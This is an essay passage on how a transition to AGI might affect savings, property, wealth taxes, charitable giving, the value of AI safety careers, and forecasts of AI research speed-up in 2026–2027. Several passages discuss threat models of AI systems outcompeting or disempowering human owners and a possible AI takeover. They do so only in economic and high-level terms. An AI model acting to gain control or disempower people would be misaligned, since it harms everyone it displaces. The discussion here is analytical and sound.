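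If Alexander is right that the law survives, taxes would too. He thinks it quite likely that voters will tax large fortunes until they stop growing faster than the economy, because unemployed people would be unlikely to tolerate immortal billionaires. So the largest fortunes may shrink even if property rights hold. This should matter little to someone with a modest pension, which a wealth tax would probably exempt.

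### How owners could keep their property but lose their share

People could lose power even if no one took anything from them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) considers a peaceful, gradual takeoff in which people start out owning everything. It compares these people to the aristocrats who owned most of the land and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats still lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without violence.

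During the Industrial Revolution, factories were a new kind of capital, and most of the growth went to new firms. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Landowners couldn't charge a factory its full value in rent because they didn't know what it would earn. Savers could miss out on growth in a similar way if AI systems can own property, because those systems would keep part of what they earn and reinvest it.

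Suppose human owners lose half their share of wealth each time the economy grows tenfold. After five such increases they own about 3 percent of all wealth, but the economy is 100,000 times larger, so they are about 3,000 times richer. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* also predicts that most people will live much better than now while their power declines. The main danger to their comfort is that AI systems might outbid them for necessities such as energy. Human owners' shares would shrink at roughly the same rate, so someone richer than their neighbour could stay richer.

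### What speed does to ownership

In a gradual takeoff, companies keep paying quarterly dividends, courts keep hearing disputes, and most owners stay the same from year to year. Old claims lose value slowly through taxes and dilution rather than becoming void on a particular day, so savers can see the losses coming and spend the money first.

A fast takeoff makes a complete loss of savings more likely, because one project could get so far ahead that its leaders could override shareholders' legal claims. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. But if nobody seizes power, speed could protect savers, since parliaments would have no time to pass new taxes and AI-owned firms would have less time to grow. For example, savers might be almost certain to keep 60 cents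 of each dollar in a gradual takeoff, but have a 40 percent chance of keeping the whole dollar and a 60 percent chance of losing it in a fast one. The fast takeoff would then leave savers with less on average, and would be much worse for anyone who needs the money to live on.

### What more wealth would buy

Whether keeping savings matters depends on what people want. People who can afford plenty of food, housing and travel are soon satisfied. The desire for status is a desire to have more than others. Other wants, such as a much longer life, a more capable mind or influence over the future, can absorb resources almost without limit.

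Kokotajlo thinks that after AGI a person may be able to buy a planet for what a house costs today. He argues that living in a nice house now is considerably better than renting a cheap flat to save half the money, while owning a whole planet with superintelligent servants would be little better than owning half of one. There isn't much that a person could do with a planet but not with half of it, so they should take the nice house.

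This argument is strong for comforts, but it depends on the benefit of extra money falling quickly. With logarithmic utility, going from half a planet to a whole one is worth as much as going from the flat to the house, because each doubles what the person has. People who find the planet example convincing must think that each doubling of wealth matters less than the last. That seems right for beds and dinners, since a person can use only so many.

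In the discussion under *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, Levin adds that once everyone has the best toilet, they won't buy another because it gets cheaper. Time then limits how much people consume, as it already does for billionaires. The person arguing with him mainly wants to buy leisure, and says money would matter much less to him once he could live on his investments. Someone like that has a savings target and little reason to save more once he reaches it.

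Land is the main comfort that might not become cheap. Suppose a family has $25,000 in shares, rents its home, and wants to buy a $500,000 house in the same town. If the economy grows a hundredfold and the family's shares keep pace, they will be worth $2.5 million. Food, clothes and medicine may be nearly free by then, but if the price of the house has also risen a hundredfold, it will cost $50 million, and the family will still be able to afford only 5 percent of it. The family might move somewhere cheaper, or to some new kind of home that AI makes possible. A family that already owned its house would be protected from the price rise.

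### Wants for rank and wants without limit

As in Maresca's race, savings can buy rank only if other people save less. Some things would stay scarce however rich the world became, including beachfront houses, old paintings and other objects from before AGI. Levin expects voters to turn some of these into public property, which would make savings less useful for getting them. Alexander also points out that people can be admired for things other than wealth. Dolly Parton and Malala Yousafzai have kinds of status that Jeff Bezos couldn't buy.

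One reply to Kokotajlo is that savings might buy a longer life. If people had to pay for each extra century, a whole planet might keep someone alive twice as long as half a planet would. Kokotajlo grants that this could make the whole planet almost twice as valuable to someone who valued each additional century as much as the last. If governments guaranteed people's lifespans, savings wouldn't matter. Kokotajlo doesn't value extremely long lives in that way himself, and it's hard to know whether anyone does, since nobody has lived long enough to find out.

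A person who wants to influence the distant future, including by saving in order to give later, may also value each extra dollar about equally. Suppose Levin's opponent is right that wealth at takeoff could fix people's shares of the universe. If the galaxy's 400 billion stars were divided in proportion to today's global wealth, around $500 trillion, someone with $100,000 would get 80 stars. If they had skipped a $7,500 trip to Italy and invested the money, they would get 86.

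Levin doubts that having $300,000 at takeoff, let alone $107,500, would bring a measurably larger share than having $100,000. For that to happen, wealth would have to be concentrated enough to shut out billions of people permanently, but not so concentrated that the very richest could also dispossess small investors, a balance he considers extremely delicate.

Small investors' property may be more secure than Levin suggests. They own so few shares that the largest owners would gain almost nothing by taking those shares, and doing so would weaken the law that protects the largest owners' own property, as Assadi argues about Alaska. But this protects small investors only while the largest owners still need the law. If a single group controlled superintelligent AI, it wouldn't need the law, and Levin would be right.

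### The case that poorer people would do well

Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten around the start of 2026, argues that well-off people in Silicon Valley should stop worrying about the permanent underclass. Alexander sees only a narrow range of outcomes, between everyone dying and plenty for all, in which a few oligarchs end up with everything. Even then, he expects people to be fine, because Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth. He jokes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He would rather people used these years to do something worth remembering than to get a moon 20 percent bigger than their neighbours'.

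Astral Codex Ten later put the argument more plainly. If the economy grows 100 times larger, $25,000 in shares becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could live as well as they do today if 1 percent of all wealth reached them, or 0.0001 percent if the economy grew a million times larger. About 2 percent of American income already goes to charity, and the government redistributes 25 percent. Astral Codex Ten concludes that growing a six-figure fortune to eight figures before the transition would buy little except pride, but still recommends saving for hard years that might come first.

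The arithmetic works on average, but some people could still get too little. Most charity and nearly all government support stay within the donor's or taxpayer's own country, so people in a country without AI wealth could get much less than 1 percent. A full 1 percent would also have to be spread evenly, because if half the money went to one favoured group, everyone else would fall below what they have now.

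The argument also relies on the owners being generous or on governments being able to make them pay. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which the rich support everyone else without any law requiring it. Each owner gives money away because the others would stop cooperating with anyone who didn't. Trammell and Ho don't know of anybody who proposes relying on this, because the owners could renegotiate or some shock could break the habit. A pledge by one person is even less secure. Amodei can keep his promise only if he still controls his wealth, and the people who won a struggle over AI might not have promised anything.

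Trammell and Ho find state support more plausible than many critics do. Rich countries already pay large sums to old and disabled people whose work employers don't value highly, and this need not stop. Some proposals would give people firmer control than a monthly payment does. The state could own shares in companies and pass on the dividends, or give the shares to citizens, who could then vote and collect dividends even if a company moved abroad. The most extreme option is for citizens to own machines that they could switch off, much as workers can now go on strike. People can also protect themselves by buying shares, which would help if the government became stingy, but hardly at all if it stopped respecting property.

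Public payments would also have to start early to keep up with savings. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten gave an illustration in which investments grow a thousandfold in the first year after the singularity and everyone receives $50,000. Someone who invests half of that immediately has $25 million a year later, as much as someone who had saved $25,000 beforehand. If the payments started a year late, the saver would have a thousand times as much as someone who could only then invest their first $25,000. A government could easily be a year late in a fast takeoff. If takeoff were gradual, growth would be slower and voters would have longer to demand payments, so a delay would cost people less.

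### When saving is worth it

The two parts of the question can be put together for Joe. Suppose he spends $60,000 a year now and has $100,000 in shares when a fast takeoff makes them 100 times more valuable. He then spends the $10 million evenly over 40 years, or $250,000 a year, and prices stay as they are. He may also get a yearly income that everybody receives. Compared with a dollar spent today, another saved dollar is worth:

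value = 100 × (60,000 ÷ (250,000 + public income))^γ

Here γ is risk aversion, as in the interest-rate formula. Someone with a high γ wants comforts but soon has enough of them. The saved dollar is worth nothing if Joe loses his shares in the transition. Given his beliefs about takeoff, it must be worth about 1.43 on average across the good fast outcomes to justify saving it, so the table also shows how likely he must be to keep his shares in order to break even.

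| Public income per year | Value at γ = 1 | Chance needed | Value at γ = 2 | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 6% | 5.8 | 25% |
| $250,000 | 12 | 12% | 1.4 | 99% |
| $2 million | 2.7 | 54% | 0.07 | Never worth it |

At γ = 1, the 24 percent chance from the earlier example would be enough to justify saving for Joe unless the public income was very large. At γ = 2, saving would almost break even with no public income, and he should spend the money now if he expected any. The bottom right value of 0.07 is close to the 0.1 he originally gave a saved dollar after a good fast takeoff, so his original table fits someone who wants comforts and expects everybody to receive a lot.

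These values also depend on how much Joe's shares grow. If his shares rose only tenfold because most of the gains went to new private companies, the values with a public income of $250,000 would fall from 12 to about 2.2 and from 1.4 to about 0.5.

For open-ended wants, γ is close to zero. A saved dollar is then worth nearly 100 whatever the public income is, and a 1.4 percent chance of keeping the shares is enough to justify saving. Someone can therefore think that savings will probably be worthless and still save as much as possible. But that decision depends on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate well, and on valuing 100 times as much consumption 100 times as highly, which most people saving for a house and a pension don't do.

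After a fast takeoff, ordinary savings matter most if governments honour existing shareholdings but do little for people who have none. Savings add little comfort if governments are generous, and nothing if governments don't respect property. Someone who cares mainly about comfort and trusts their government to share the gains can therefore reasonably spend more now, while someone who trusts it more to protect property than to provide welfare has more reason to save.

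Savings are more likely to be useful in a gradual takeoff, because their owner can spend them along the way. If Maria sells the last of her shares in year 12, it doesn't matter to her whether the law still recognises them in year 15.

A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* argues that investing is especially important outside the United States, because countries without big AI companies would have less to tax and could afford only a small basic income. A saver in Portugal or Kenya could get some of the gains by owning American AI shares, but would be trusting a foreign government to protect the property of people who can't vote there.

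## What one person's gift or career achieves, for others and for the giver

Someone who wants to influence the distant future can give money away now, or invest it and give after the transition to AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo argued for giving now in the discussion under L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). Very few people pay to influence how AI develops, so a donor now competes with perhaps billions of dollars. After the transition, the donor would compete with everyone who had kept their wealth, a total he put at around $100 trillion. If the current total is $10 billion, a $1 million gift is one part in 10,000 of it, but would be one part in 100 million of the later total. Donors could use the money now to lobby AI companies to change the rules their models follow, for example, or to get promises about the rights of future beings.

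Money could still matter a lot later. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Paul Christiano writes that the distribution of wealth shortly after human-level AI arrives may have very long-lasting effects, whereas the distribution a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world.

### The sum behind giving now

One reply to Kokotajlo put numbers on the choice. They concern existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future.

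1. The world's wealth is about $500 trillion, so $1 million is 2 billionths of it. An investor might keep that share through the transition, if good returns make up for the chance of confiscation.
2. Less than 3 percent of income now goes to broadly altruistic causes, and only a tiny part of that to the distant future. Most owners may care mainly about life near home and be willing to trade away distant resources. The donor could therefore have at least ten times as much influence as their share of wealth suggests, or 20 billionths.
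3. Suppose donors will give about $10 billion to AI safety before the long-term future is settled, and that another $10 billion would cut existential risk by 1 percentage point. A gift of $1 million is a ten-thousandth of that, so it cuts the risk by 1 in a million, or 1,000 billionths.

The reply rounds the second figure down to 10 billionths and concludes that giving now is about 100 times better. Without the rounding, giving now is 50 times better. The reply also writes the cut in risk as "10e-6", which is 10 in a million. The division gives 1 in a million, and the conclusion uses this correct figure.

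The table starts from the unrounded version and changes the inputs.

| Assumption | Giving now (billionths) | Saving to give later (billionths) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 | 20 | Now, by 50 times |
| The extra $10 billion cuts risk by 0.1 points | 100 | 20 | Now, by 5 times |
| The extra $10 billion cuts risk by 0.01 points | 10 | 20 | Later, by 2 times |
| The saver has a 25% chance of keeping the money | 1,000 | 5 | Now, by 200 times |
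| The saver's share of world wealth grows tenfold | 1,000 | 200 | Now, by 5 times |
| A future without catastrophe is worth 7% of the best possible one | 70 | 19 | Now, by about 4 times |
| Both of the last two | 70 | 186 | Later, by almost 3 times |

The 7 percent is Will's estimate for 2035 in Forethought's comparison of early and late AGI. At that value, preventing a catastrophe preserves less value, and a donor who can steer part of the future has more to improve. The reply ignores this by treating a billionth of influence and a billionth reduction in risk as equally valuable. This assumption favours saving if the future would go well anyway, because little would be left to steer.

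A tenfold rise in the saver's share is a strong assumption, because investments that grow tenfold don't increase the saver's share if the world's wealth also grows tenfold.

The first row depends on how much other people give. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled this from the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. In the main scenario, funding for AI safety rises from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $0.41 billion in 2027, then jumps to $6.84 billion a year from 2028. The field can use only $0.92 billion of that well in 2028 and can't use the full amount until 2033, so about $20 billion accumulates unspent before then. The field would therefore use roughly $14 billion from 2028 to 2032, so the reply's $10 billion is a fair guess if the future is settled around then.

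This suggests giving before the jump, since $1 million in 2027 would add to a small budget, while the same gift in 2029 might wait to be spent. Chuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast, and most of the money in it depends on the value of two AI companies.

Takeoff speed changes the value of both giving and saving. Suppose that in a fast takeoff a gift does a tenth as much good, because charities have no time to use it, and a saver has a 25 percent chance of keeping the money. Giving now would still be 20 times better than saving. In a gradual takeoff, other donors have more time to give. If they gave $50 billion instead of $10 billion, and each doubling of the total still cut the risk by 1 percentage point, an extra $1 million would cut it by only 200 billionths. If the saver's share of wealth also grew tenfold, giving and saving would be equally good.

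The case for saving to give is strongest if takeoff is gradual and property rights hold, and even then it needs generous assumptions. In a comment on *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, Tristan Cook guesses that capital most likely won't be useful after superintelligence and favours giving faster. Another commenter points out that AI could go well for people and badly for animals, so someone who gives mainly to animal welfare might still have good uses for the money later.

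### Saving to give during the takeoff

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the idea that large donors should invest their money now and spend most of it while AI is transforming research. They think investments could plausibly return 10 to 100 times their value. By then, donors could also pay for AI systems to do research, and those who adapted faster than big institutions could find bargains. The money could speed up work on biodefence, computer security and understanding how AI models work inside.

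Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published by the grant-making platform Manifund, replies that other donors' money will grow too, because people who will become donors through their AI shares are already invested in AI. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the funding. If that donor waits until the $1 billion becomes $10 billion, everyone else's $100 billion a year will have become $1 trillion, and the donor will provide about 1 percent. MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give 5 percent of their current budget before the end of 2029, but Manifund thinks 30 to 50 percent is better.

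That comparison is between a small field today and nearly all the new philanthropy later, most of which will go to other causes. TNW puts the expected new giving from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's founders and employees at about $37 billion a year. If we use Chuzeville's $6.84 billion for AI safety alone, and let it grow tenfold as well, the donor would provide about 13 percent. Giving now would still buy a share about four times as large, but that is a much smaller advantage.

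New organisations also need time to work out what to do and earn people's trust, and donors need time to see which grants worked. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* gives two examples of work that takes time: growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. MacAskill partly shares this worry, since his plan might fail if good philanthropy depends on learning step by step in the real world. If it does, the plan would almost certainly fail in a two-month takeoff.

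Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the plan doesn't account for how much value the money would lose. He argues that by the time donors spend it, either people will be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well and funding will be plentiful. Another commenter traces the disagreement to MacAskill's belief, shown in the 7 percent row of the table, that the futures in which people survive differ enormously in value.

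Even Forethought thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who are unlikely to run out of good grants to make this year.

### What the giver gets back

Nobody in the exchange under Rudolf's essay worked out what a donor gains personally from a safer world, but combining the reply's figure with an official US one gives a rough estimate.

American agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, which they call the value of a statistical life. The US Coast Guard explains that a value of $13.2 million means people would pay about $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, not that a particular person is worth that much. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

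If a $1 million gift cuts the giver's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in a million, the benefit to the giver is worth $14.20, or 1.4 cents per $1,000 given. The same gift saves an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive, at $125 each. Both estimates assume that every existential catastrophe kills everyone, which overstates the benefits because people might survive under an AI that had taken control.

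| Cut in risk from an extra $10 billion | Expected lives saved by $1 million | Cost per life | Benefit to the giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,000 | $125 | $14.20 |
| 0.1 points | 800 | $1,250 | $1.42 |
| 0.01 points | 80 | $12,500 | $0.14 |

For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* cites an older model that put the cost of saving the life of someone alive today through AI safety at $16 to $12,000. That range is even wider than the table's.

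To pay for itself, the gift would have to be about 70,000 times as effective as in the first row. A fast takeoff might make early safety work more valuable, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued. If it made the gift 100 times as effective, the giver would get back $1,420. If the giver also expected good AI to extend their remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, and valued every year equally, the benefit would be 35 times larger, or $49,700. That is still only about 5 cents for each dollar given. No plausible takeoff speed would make the gift pay for itself for an ordinary donor.

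Someone rich enough to pay a thousand times as much as a typical American for the same safety would value the first row's gift at $14,200, or about $497,000 assuming the longer life. A billionaire who wants to live for centuries could therefore have a partly selfish reason to fund AI safety, however fast takeoff is.

For everyone else, the decision depends on how much they care about strangers. In the first row, the gift is worth making for anyone who values a stranger's life at more than about 1/110,000 of their own. In the last row, the threshold is about 1/1,100. Someone who would pay $5,000 to save a stranger, and whose own life is worth $14.2 million by the official measure, values a stranger's life at about 1/2,800 of their own. That person should make the gift in the first two rows but would do better with GiveWell's charities in the third.

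These figures are averages based on guesses, and the gift would almost certainly change nothing. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people shouldn't take such estimates literally, and that anyone who starts out sceptical should lower them a lot. In his experience, the more closely GiveWell examined an estimate, the more unjustified optimism it found. If the 1-point figure had only a 10 percent chance of being right, and the gift otherwise did nothing, it would still save an expected 800 people. With a 1 percent chance, it would save an expected 80, and GiveWell's charities would be the better choice.

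### When a safer AI comes later

Safety work may also delay superintelligence, and a selfish person has a reason to dislike that. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. On average, they have about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would stop ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching now raises life expectancy when:

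(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. The limit also falls if people care less about distant years. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years now, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The limit then drops to about 44 percent.

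Bostrom's figures also show how much life expectancy the giver gains from the $1 million gift. A 1 in a million cut in risk adds 21 minutes for someone with 40 years left, and about 12 hours for someone who expects to live another 1,400 years.

But in his model, a person with 40 years left on average has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. If the gift delayed superintelligence by 21 minutes, that person's chance of dying during the wait would be 1 in a million, which would cancel the benefit. A healthy 30-year-old has a much lower annual chance of dying and could accept a longer wait, while an 85-year-old could accept only a much shorter one. An old person acting selfishly would therefore want to fund research that makes AI safer without slowing it down.

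Bostrom finds that if safety improves over time, a delay is often worthwhile, but usually for only a few years unless the initial danger is very high and progress on safety is slow. Under many assumptions, he favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, which would slow the last stage of takeoff.

One critic objects that Bostrom's simple model would also approve of killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, since the expected years of life are the same, which most people would find appalling. This is a strong objection to using the model to decide for everybody, but not to using it to describe what a selfish person would want. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and counting them would make preventing extinction far more important than avoiding a few years' delay.

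### A paid career

Taking a safety job can cost a person very little money, unlike making a large donation. An accountant who moves to a safety organisation at the same pay, for example, loses no income.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates what a career achieves in "microdooms", each of which is a 1 in a million cut in existential risk. One of its models assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with each new person adding less than the one before:

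cut from one more person = 20 points × ln((N + 1) ÷ N) ÷ ln(100,000)

N is the number of people already in the field. The estimate is about 49 microdooms if N is 350, and 16 if N is about 1,100, a count from late 2025.

Another of its models divides a 10-point cut in risk among the 350 people, for an average of 286 microdooms each. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* points out that such averages overstate what an extra researcher adds, because the chance that 500 researchers prevent a disaster is much more than half the chance that 1,000 do.

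Hazem (2026), a first-year student choosing a career, made a more sceptical estimate in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* It assumes that each doubling of all safety research cuts the risk by 5 percent of its current level, that a new graduate has 3.6 working years before AGI and is less productive than senior colleagues, and that there is a 70 percent chance that someone equally good would otherwise have taken the job. Hazem concluded that a career in AI safety does as much good as giving more than $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities.

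Hazem attributed a 0.75 percent chance of catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, which had estimated 25 percent. Hazem now endorses the post only as an example of what sceptical assumptions imply. Multiplying the post's stated inputs also gives about half the total benefit Hazem reports. The table uses those inputs with each of the two risk estimates and counts only people alive today.

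| Estimate | Microdooms per career | Expected lives saved | Benefit to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microdooms model, 350 people in the field | 49 | 390,000 | $700 |
| Microdooms model, 1,100 people | 16 | 130,000 | $230 |
| Hazem's inputs, 25% risk | 0.6 | 4,900 | $9 |
| Hazem's inputs, 0.75% risk | 0.02 | 150 | $0.26 |

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives about 40 years of life saved per year of a researcher's work in its low case, and its median case works out to about a million. Other estimates vary as much. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk, so better calculations won't narrow the range much.

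In every row, the worker's own benefit from a safer world is tiny, so a selfish person should choose a job for its pay, security and enjoyment. A programmer who leaves a $180,000 job for a safety job paying $120,000 gives up $600,000 over ten years, but only $216,000 if AGI arrives after 3.6 years and makes pay irrelevant. A sudden takeoff soon would therefore shorten both the career and the period of lower pay. A gradual takeoff would lengthen both, and the lost pay would matter more because the programmer might need the savings.

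Even the smaller cost is hundreds of times the largest benefit to the worker shown in the table, so the programmer needs some other reason to move. Saving an expected 4,900 lives for $216,000 works out to about $44 per life, which even a little concern for strangers would justify. Someone who would earn the same in the safety job and enjoy it more would have reason to move even without that concern.

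### Work that does harm

All these estimates assume that safety work helps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Hazem that the hard part is making the effect positive. He thinks useless research does harm by taking attention from better work, and that people who exaggerate their results encourage false hope. Dickens believes much past safety research was harmful because it made AI easier to sell, which sped up its development.

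If a career has a 90 percent chance of reducing the risk and a 10 percent chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected benefit is 80 percent of what it would be if it were certain to reduce the risk. With chances of 55 and 45 percent, the expected benefit falls to 10 percent. If the career is more likely to increase the risk than reduce it, the person would do more good in another job. Gifts have the same problem, since a donor pays for somebody else's research, which could also increase the risk.

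Dickens advises people not to start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why earlier work did harm and how they will avoid repeating that harm. This advice matters most if takeoff is fast, because in a gradual takeoff, a researcher whose methods turn out mainly to help companies sell stronger AI has years to notice and move to something else.

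## How fast the change is likely to be, and whether there will be time to respond

In autumn 2026, several forecasters concluded that AI had begun to speed up AI research enough for a takeoff to start within a year or two. Most businesses were adopting AI much more slowly, so a household might see AI overtake people in a matter of months and still have years before its own wages changed much.

### How fast AI is improving

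METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that those of the best public models are up to 27 hours. At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year and could reach nearly seven working weeks by November 2027.

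This doesn't mean it could replace the person for seven weeks. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are mostly self-contained problems in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it times people who are new to the project. AI does worse on messier work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

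OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. So on OpenAI's own work, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is nearer 3 hours than the 27 hours in METR's tests. If agents improved at real work as quickly as they have on METR's tests, their performance on real work would be about a year behind their test results.

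Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening. He finds that the length of tasks agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. An employer deciding whether to replace someone probably cares more about 80 percent reliability than 50 percent. But progress at lower reliability has been quick. Agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, a higher rate than they achieved on two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

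Another measure is pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

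Pachocki expects further new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate of improvement and less than five months at the new one.

The new rate may not last. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only partly to AI doing the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the loss could fall more slowly once the backlog of improvements runs out. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape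 comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

The evidence that most changed forecasters' minds came from Anthropic's internal data, which the company let METR examine for 11 weeks. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using AI.

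Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause of the speed-up. METR thought that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

How quickly research speeds up from here depends on how much progress it takes to double the speed again. The table starts from research at twice its old speed and shows two invented cases. In one, every doubling takes as much progress as AI used to make in a year. In the other, the first doubling takes that much, and each later one takes twice as much as the one before.

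| Speed of research | Time taken if every doubling needs the same progress | Time taken if each needs twice as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| ×2 to ×4 | 6 months | 6 months |
| ×4 to ×8 | 3 months | 6 months |
| ×8 to ×16 | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| ×16 to ×32 | 3 weeks | 6 months |
| Total | about 11 months | 24 months |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

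nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that the speed-up is compounding at all. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same one-time gain later. Its models would then keep improving at the new speed without accelerating further. This is a serious alternative, because coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up.

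The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, took METR's estimate as a reason to move its forecasts earlier. All the forecasters in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers.

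| Method | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost that better models give to software research | July or December 2027 |
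| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | 2027 |
| The project's full model, fitted to METR's estimate | February 2027 |

They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In many of their scenarios, then, AI goes from automating AI research to automating white-collar work in a matter of months.

The dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on staff's reports about themselves. The forecasts have also changed a great deal in a short time. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would have put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates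 only slightly earlier than before. Even the project's most aggressive forecast at that time gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up as large as the one the forecasters now infer. Since the forecast moved this far in three months, it could also move back.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still think those risks are a few years away. Paul Christiano, who devised the output test for a slow takeoff, now sees a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people.

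Joe's 70 percent probability of a fast takeoff is easier to defend than it was a year ago, though the evidence doesn't establish it. Maria would have to explain why automated research won't compound, and nostalgebraist's argument is one possible answer.

### Fast in the laboratory, slow at home

An early takeoff would probably come mostly from better software, and so start inside a few companies. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects governments and industries other than software to still be making fairly limited use of AI. If that happens in 2035 instead, businesses and officials will have had a decade to get used to systems as good as today's.

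A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that share has stopped growing.

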